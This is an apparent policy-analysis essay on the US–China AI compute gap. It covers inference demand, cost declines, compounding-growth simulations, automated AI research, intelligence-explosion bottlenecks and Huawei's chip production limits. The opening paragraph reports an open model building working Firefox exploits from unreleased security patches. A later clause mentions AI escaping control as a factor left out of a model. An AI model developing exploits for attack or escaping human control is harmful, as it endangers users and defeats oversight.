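Some valuable jobs need very few agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the weaknesses by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. A tenfold advantage in compute helps little against an opponent who needs so little compute to do this much damage.

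AI models are not yet closely comparable to employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A company can still get a lot of useful work from such models, but it needs people to assign and check that work, and adding chips does not increase the number of those people. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will be dramatically more capable. If he is right, ten times as many agents will get through more work but won't solve problems that are much harder.

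### Are chips or customers in short supply?

A tenfold lead in compute is useful only if there is enough work for the chips. In 2026, companies inside and outside China wanted more AI than they could run. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Some American start-ups lease chips from cloud companies and resell the computing time. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, these start-ups found it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and some began to buy their own hardware.

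The shortage in China looks worse. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after it launched K3. Bresnick (2026) writes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad.

China seems to be short of chips more than of places to put them. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it will have over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include ordinary computing, so they don't measure AI compute, but the US lead of 2.3 to 1 in data-centre capacity is much smaller than its lead of about 8 or 11 to 1 in AI compute. Reports of empty Chinese data centres might suggest that nobody wants the computing, but Everlyn and colleagues call this picture of China a lazy assumption.

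Chan's testimony contains the best-known objection to judging the contest by compute. He grants that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever people can). But he says Chinese policymakers have a different goal, which is to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services through their "AI Plus" programme. They are especially interested in robots, because China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that robots share with electric cars and smartphones. China's latest five-year plan makes physical AI a priority, and local governments help run centres where human operators produce training data for robots.

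The objection is strongest where AI needs something that chips cannot supply. An AI worker can design a better machine part, but someone has to make it, and a country with more factories can try out more designs. A hospital has to reorganise its records and routines before it gets much from a diagnostic model. If these other inputs are scarce in the United States, many of its extra AI workers will do jobs of little value. If, for illustration, the value of AI work rose with the square root of its quantity, ten times the compute would bring only about 3.2 times the value.

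Chan has stronger evidence of China's intentions than of its results. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which is very few for an economy of China's size. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but download counts don't measure how much the models are used. Chan himself ranks two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, as the leaders in self-driving cars. A Chinese factory using AI to plan production also needs inference compute, so successful adoption would worsen China's chip shortage.

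*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the US and Chinese economies and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Heim's. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI only assists people. Once AI can produce independently, growth depends mainly on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. Heim would agree that the number of agents matters most in that case, but he would dispute that China can increase it quickly, because every agent needs compute. The forecast for China is therefore only as reliable as the simulation's assumption about how fast the number of Chinese agents will grow.

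### The falling cost of a given capability

Chips are scarce even though AI is getting cheaper so quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the science test GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

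The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance.

At 13-fold a year, costs fall tenfold in about 11 months. In 11 months, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could therefore do as much AI work of today's quality as its rival can do now. This estimate is somewhat too favourable to China, because part of the fall in cost probably comes from cheaper chips, which do not let existing chips do more work. Even so, it implies that a compute shortage delays access to any fixed capability by a year or two at most.

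The rival gets cheaper AI too, so the ratio of compute between the countries stays the same, but it matters less for some kinds of work. A country needs only so many AI systems to translate documents or answer customers' complaints. Once both countries can run all they need, having ten times the compute gives no further advantage in these jobs. Research and hacking have no such obvious limit, so the country with more chips keeps its advantage there.

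So far, buyers have responded to lower costs by asking for more work and better models. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Part of that money pays for training, but a company could not sustain that spending if its customers were content with 2023 capabilities. Demand for the newest models keeps compute scarce even as older capabilities become almost free.

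*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites falling inference costs to argue against relying on the American lead. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet it had not gained a lasting lead in capability. Heim could accept all of this because his argument assumes that the two countries' models are equally good. The objection would weaken his argument only if cheaper inference also removed the American advantage in how much AI each country can run, which it has not done for the newest models.

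Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which makes the threat from open models smaller than it appears. The o3 example supports this, since both models came from OpenAI. Chinese companies therefore cannot count on being the cheap option, even for old capabilities.

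### Whose models run on American chips

Heim also expected a lack of compute to limit China's influence abroad, because China would have little capacity to spare for foreign customers. Open models have weakened this part of the argument, since a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights and let others supply the chips to run it.

According to Bresnick, American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market. Inference companies rent this capacity to run whichever models their customers choose. American ones such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks offer Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources that help companies run them on its chips. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The spread of American data centres to Latin America, the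 Middle East and Southeast Asia therefore makes Chinese models easier to use there.

How much this harms the United States depends on the definition of power. When an American company runs Qwen on American chips, as Airbnb might for the customer-service agent that Chan mentions, the company benefits from the work and the cloud provider collects the rent. Where the model was made hardly matters to Heim's claim about productivity. A Brazilian company that runs DeepSeek in a nearby American-owned data centre adds to Brazil's output, and the United States earns only the rent and the profit on the chips.

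China gains influence and some revenue for its laboratories, and users become familiar with its models. Developers who build their products around a Chinese model may stay with its successors. But China does not control the chips these users depend on. Washington could press American cloud companies to drop Chinese models, though customers could then move the weights to another provider. Compute in the United States is therefore a source of leverage, but it does not by itself make the world use American AI.

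### Does the advantage compound?

Heim's last step is that a lead in deployed AI grows over time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives one reason it might. After AGI, economic growth could keep accelerating, and an initial lead would then keep widening. Suppose the follower takes the same path as the leader but stays one year behind. The leader is 3% richer if the economy grows 3% a year, but twice as rich if it doubles every year.

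Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tested compounding with a simulation for RAND. He modelled a leader and a follower that each produce a single good using capital, human labour and AI labour. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology quality (*x*), AI deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*), all as logarithms. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change at these rates:

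- technology gap: λₓ*x* + β*z*
- deployment gap: ρ*x* + λ_z*z*, minus a penalty if deployment runs ahead of hardware
- hardware gap: μ*y* + λₕ*h*, where *y* is the gap in income

The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means imitation and investment by the follower gradually close the gap. A positive λₓ means better AI speeds up further AI progress, so the technology gap grows on its own. The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. The leader learns from deployment how to improve its models (β), better models encourage more deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If hardware limits deployment, only the deployment that the hardware can support contributes to learning.

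Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Sytsma ran the model for 20 simulated years with 4,000 combinations drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment adjusted. The gap closed in about a fifth of runs. In the rest, the gap was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

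The headline result depends heavily on the assumption that AI progress feeds itself. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, made that assumption. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. A hundredfold gap occurred in about 78% of them, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Sytsma makes clear that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

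The top of the range for λₓ also assumes that the leader permanently keeps a quarter of the extra speed it gains from automating AI research. Chinese laboratories have so far copied American methods within months, so a quarter may be too high.

Other simplifications make extreme outcomes easier to reach. The model assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly and that the follower does not try harder to catch up as it falls further behind. If the follower did try harder, Sytsma notes, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The model also leaves out allies, trade in AI services and accidents with AI that escapes control, and it is not fitted to the United States and China. In his shorter article of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to build and deploy at scale could give it a path to an advantage without frontier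 models.

The 82 exceptions are the closest match to Heim's argument, because in them the lead grows through deployment and investment alone. In 80 of them, the leader used its higher income to buy more hardware, ran more AI on it, learned from doing so and became richer still. When hardware is the limit and investment adjusts quickly, this loop sustains itself only if

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ)

Suppose imitation halves the technology and hardware gaps every three and a half years, so both λ values are −0.2. Sytsma's values of μ correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure. At 10%, any β above 0.2 is enough, but β has to exceed 0.6 at 5% and 1.8 at 2%. The last of these is above Sytsma's range of 0 to 1.

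Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan's testimony. That is about 2% of American GDP. By this rough comparison, current investment is too low for the loop to run away unless imitation is much slower. If the gaps took seven years to halve, a β of 0.4 would be enough.

Compounding by this route is also slower and easier to stop. It took a median of 14.5 years to produce a hundredfold gap, compared with 10 years when AI progress was self-reinforcing. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's technology and hardware once the leader is five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases driven by deployment and investment, but in only 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing progress.

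A country can gain a great deal from its compute without becoming a hundred times richer than its rival. Having ten times as many AI workers would be valuable even if the ratio never grew. But in the model, a lead becomes very hard to reverse mainly when AI speeds up its own development, so the compute available for AI research matters more than the compute that serves the rest of the economy.

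## The argument from automated AI research

At the leading laboratories, AI systems already write code, run experiments and propose ideas. The more of this work they take over, the more research a company can get by adding chips. Anthropic concludes that a company with more compute will develop better algorithms, which will give it a lasting lead.

A company with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more ideas, so it finds better algorithms sooner. Those algorithms let the same chips train stronger models and run more automated researchers, which speeds up the next round of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) give a small early example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

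This loop may still be a poor basis for a national lead. Extra chips might speed up research only slightly, and a faster laboratory might not stay ahead for long.

### From compute to research speed

Ten times as many researchers don't make discoveries ten times as fast. They duplicate each other's work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Economists represent this with a power below one:

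relative research speed = R^p

Here R is the ratio of two laboratories' research compute, and p is a number between 0 and 1. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. This gives p = ln(1.9) ÷ ln(3.5), or about 0.5. The estimate is rough, so the table also shows a lower and a higher value of p.

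| Compute advantage | Research speed at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack's two laboratories) | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 5.1 to 1 (OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 to 1 | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 5.0 times |

At p = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed, and losing three-quarters of its compute only halves its speed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that even a 15% cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable would delay runaway AI progress by only about a year.

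The exponent on compute should rise as AI takes over research from people. A company that gets ten times the chips today doesn't also get ten times the human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute contributes the other two-thirds of research effort, ten times the compute with the same staff multiplies effort by 10^(2/3), or 4.6. Duplication at p = 0.5 reduces this to research that is 2.2 times as fast. Once AI does all the research, chips supply the thinking as well as the experiments, and the same advantage makes research 3.2 times as fast. Automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable, though by less than the phrase "compute becomes research" might suggest.

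Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. If software improves 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5, or about 1.45 times as fast.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

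Better algorithms could let a laboratory run thousands of extra automated researchers on the chips it already has. Those researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute indefinitely. If σ is below 1, research speed has a limit that only more compute can raise.

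Whitfill and Wu put this into a formula for the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. F combines K and L, and σ determines how easily one can replace the other. The power λ allows for duplicated work, φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones, and θ is a constant. With σ below 1, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips requires φ to be above 1, meaning each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off runaway progress without AI.

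The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and for every 1% fall in its relative price, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so research labour can replace compute quite easily.

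Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so fast. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking cannot make up for a lack of experiments.

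The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times training compute. A wrong ratio doesn't distort the results if it is constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both. The effect would be larger in the second version, because estimating research compute from training compute puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The first version isn't very robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ was 0.89, which is low enough to imply a ceiling.

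Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that compute may well become a bottleneck, but probably late. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he works out how high the ceiling would be, using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is the speed of research, and K, L and Y all equal 1 today. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, Y approaches α^(1/ρ). Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at one half. The last column of the table uses two-thirds, to match the estimate that salaries make up a third of costs.

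| σ | ρ | Maximum speed if α = 1/2 | Maximum speed if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research had the same σ as American manufacturing, about 0.7, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it only about six times as fast as today. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible and doubts ceilings below 30-fold, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early, which a washing-machine factory can't do. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he finds, the bottleneck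 makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

The value of α matters a great deal, though Davidson treats it as a minor detail. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 times today's speed to less than eight. Anyone who still believes that 30 times is possible would have to put ρ between about −0.12 and 0.

His other objections to the manufacturing estimates are stronger. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and they don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips.

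Over the past decade, the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck objection, which holds that only experiments near that size count. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

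The AI Futures Project stresses the bottleneck more than Davidson does. In its model, near-superintelligent AIs, each as productive as the best human researchers, enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold, but progress speeds up only 25-fold. This estimate still falls between the speed-ups that Davidson's formula gives for a thousandfold increase in labour, which are about 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0.

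The AI Futures Project uses its estimate to argue that Chinese talent cannot make up for American chips, because a talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" next to a thousandfold increase. That goes too far. If a thousandfold increase makes research 25 times as fast, speed rises with the increase to the power of about 0.47, so four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast, which equals Parrack's figure for 3.5 times the compute. The true effect of numbers alone would be smaller, since part of the 25-fold gain comes from better researchers, and the AI Futures Project doubts that China has a talent advantage at all.

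Much larger speed-ups on fixed compute are conceivable but would be hard to achieve. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks down a 2,500-fold speed-up into four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment.

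### When a better model can outweigh more chips

If thinking cannot replace experiments, better AI researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas, and the country with more chips pulls ahead, though its lead does not grow indefinitely. If the compute ratio stays at 10 to 1, everything else scales with compute, and neither side learns the other's secrets, the follower trails by the time the leader took to increase its compute tenfold. That is 18 months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 29 months at OpenAI's 2026 rate of about 2.6-fold.

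On these assumptions, China's lag would grow from the current four to eight months towards 18 or 30 months, then level off. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop distillation. This calculation gives that forecast some support, but it depends on far better secrecy than the laboratories have managed so far.

The outcome is very different if thinking can replace experiments. Research effort then depends on how many automated researchers a laboratory can run, which is proportional to its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips can match it if its algorithms are ten times as efficient. While algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of 25 months. If automated research improved them five times as fast, a lead of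 five months would be enough.

A small lead in model quality when research becomes fully automated could therefore outweigh a large disadvantage in compute. For now this favours the United States, which leads in both. Freedom Frequency estimates the US lead in models at six to nine months, longer than the five months in this example. The worst case for the United States would be to lose that lead just before research becomes fully automated.

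Having its weights stolen would harm the leader less than falling behind in model quality, because compute share protects it quite well against a rival with an equally good model but much less well against one with a better model. A thief could run only a tenth as many copies of the same AI researchers, and at p = 0.5 its research would be about a third as fast as the leader's.

### How much AI speeds up research today

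Most figures on AI's contribution to research come from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues have collected several:

- In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in April 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.
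- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, but the company evidently found these systems worth scarce chips.

AI has also improved at the less mechanical parts of research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time.

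These gains don't translate fully into faster research, because people are only one of its inputs. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The amount of code written is an even weaker measure of research speed, because a laboratory may be waiting for chips to run it on.

If AI were already speeding up research a lot, models should be improving faster than before. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, but Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. These figures predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the effect is probably larger now. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028. METR's simple extrapolation is slower, with AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

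Nobody has published comparable figures for Chinese laboratories. They can use their own models and some American ones for research, but Moonshot's struggle to serve its customers suggests that they have few chips to spare for running thousands of automated researchers. Epoch AI considers this a reason the capability gap could widen even if the compute ratio stays the same.

### From faster research to a lasting lead

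Doubling the speed of research produces a growing lead only if the results keep making further research faster. The main obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Laboratories have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and can make each only once.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or people. It multiplies three quantities:

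return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

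The measured effect is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Spreading Anthropic's fourfold gain over those 16 points gives a gain of about 9% per point. If people contribute only a third of research effort, the figure is about 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself. It would already do so if both the tenfold estimate and Anthropic's fourfold gain were right, but the first is the fastest estimate of progress and the second is probably exaggerated. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow and do not rule out self-sustaining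 acceleration in the near future.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is less pessimistic about the loop. It separates AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, from its *efficiency*, how much research it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory has more and more AI labour but still waits for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, it has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

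Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if both figures are above 1. His estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, acceleration becomes self-sustaining 49% of the time. That share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and including shortages of compute for experiments could only lower the 49%.

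These conditions also determine the value of a head start. If progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down, the leader's early discoveries matter less over time, and the gap settles at a size set by the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's. If progress speeds up, the lead keeps growing, and a rival that automates its research later may not be able to catch up.

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of its AI 2027 scenario, allows a rough calculation of the second case. It predicts that algorithmic progress will become five times as fast once AI can do the job of the best human coders quickly and cheaply. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers. The forecast gives a 15% chance that this comes at once. Otherwise, human researchers would need a median of four more years to reach it, and a leader moving five times as fast would need about ten months.

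Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches the first milestone seven months after the American leader and has a fifth as much compute. At p = 0.5, its research takes 2.2 times as long, so it needs about 22 months for the next step and finishes 19 months behind. This assumes that the Chinese laboratory learns nothing from the leader, which has never been true.

Whether faster research makes leaks more or less harmful depends on how quickly a rival gets the leader's ideas. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a rival gets every improvement after six months, the leader's algorithms are about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If automation makes progress four times as fast and the delay stays at six months, the leader's are nine times as efficient. But the rival's own automated researchers could shorten the delay by working out the leader's methods from its products and papers. Cutting the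 delay to six weeks would bring the advantage back to about 1.7 times.

The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if their employers kept them isolated on a secure base, without phones, to protect secrets. Automation might ease this problem, since a lab that needs fewer people has fewer who can take its secrets to a competitor.

Even an accelerating lead in algorithms would eventually run into limits, because a given chip can do only so much useful work, however good the software. Davidson and Houlden include such limits in their model. Once the leader's progress slows near the limit, the follower can catch up in algorithms, but the difference in compute remains. Before then, the leader would have had a period of much greater power, which might be enough to change the balance between the two countries permanently.

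A leader could also use that period to widen the compute gap. Cunningham and colleagues find that spending the revenue from AI on more chips can sustain acceleration even when better algorithms alone cannot. This feedback loop works more slowly than software research, because someone has to build the chips, data centres and power plants. China can build these too, so the loop favours the United States only as long as American companies add compute faster than Chinese ones.

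## How long the compute gap can last

The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, new chips soon outnumber old ones, so the American lead lasts only as long as American companies keep getting most of the new chips.

If the world's stock grows *g*-fold in a year, a country that starts with share *s* of the stock and takes share *a* of the additions ends the year with

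new share = *a* + (*s* − *a*) ÷ *g*

The table applies this to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that grows 2.5-fold a year. China starts with 10% and takes either 4% or 20% of the additions.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, in millions | 20 | 50 | 125 | 313 |
| China's stock with 4% of additions, in millions | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| China's share | 10% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
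| China's stock with 20% of additions, in millions | 2.0 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 60.5 |
| China's share | 10% | 16.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

If China gets 4% of the compute added, its compute grows nearly sevenfold in three years, but its share of the total falls by more than half. If it gets 20%, its share almost doubles over the same period. Chip wear hardly matters at this rate of growth, because chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the stock.

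So the gap will last for as long as China can neither make nor buy a much larger part of each year's new chips.

### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Each chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes logic dies, and the memory company CXMT has begun to make HBM.

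SMIC's first problem is equipment. The most advanced factories print circuits with lithography machines made almost exclusively by the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep the best of these out of China. SMIC uses an older type and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. This limits SMIC to what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process, or slightly better. According to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's plans, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030 and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

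Equipment controls have done less to limit the number of dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), describes how Chinese companies stockpile tools. Japan and the Netherlands often copy new American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of machines. The report conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year.

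Many of those dies would not work. *Yield*, the fraction that do, was reportedly below 50% at SMIC in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same class of process, according to Epoch AI. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres will. Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the new Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

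Memory is now the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the meantime, by Patel and colleagues' count, and China ended up with about 13 million foreign stacks. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought the Chinese memory maker CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

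Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on other sources of memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the 1.5 million chips have no HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for *prefill*, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models, and predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were roughly right about chips with HBM, of which Epoch AI counts 750,000, but they did not foresee how many Huawei would make without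 it.

Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which shipped in 2022, and is slower than Huawei's 910C. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so Huawei will have to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies in each package.

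Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its newest system is supposed to connect 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei does not publish measurements showing how badly. Huawei compares better on price. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, although the B300 still offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

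China has a better chance of overcoming its software limit than any other, because improving software requires no foreign machines. Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Good software can improve performance as much as a new generation of hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

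### Forecasts of Huawei's output

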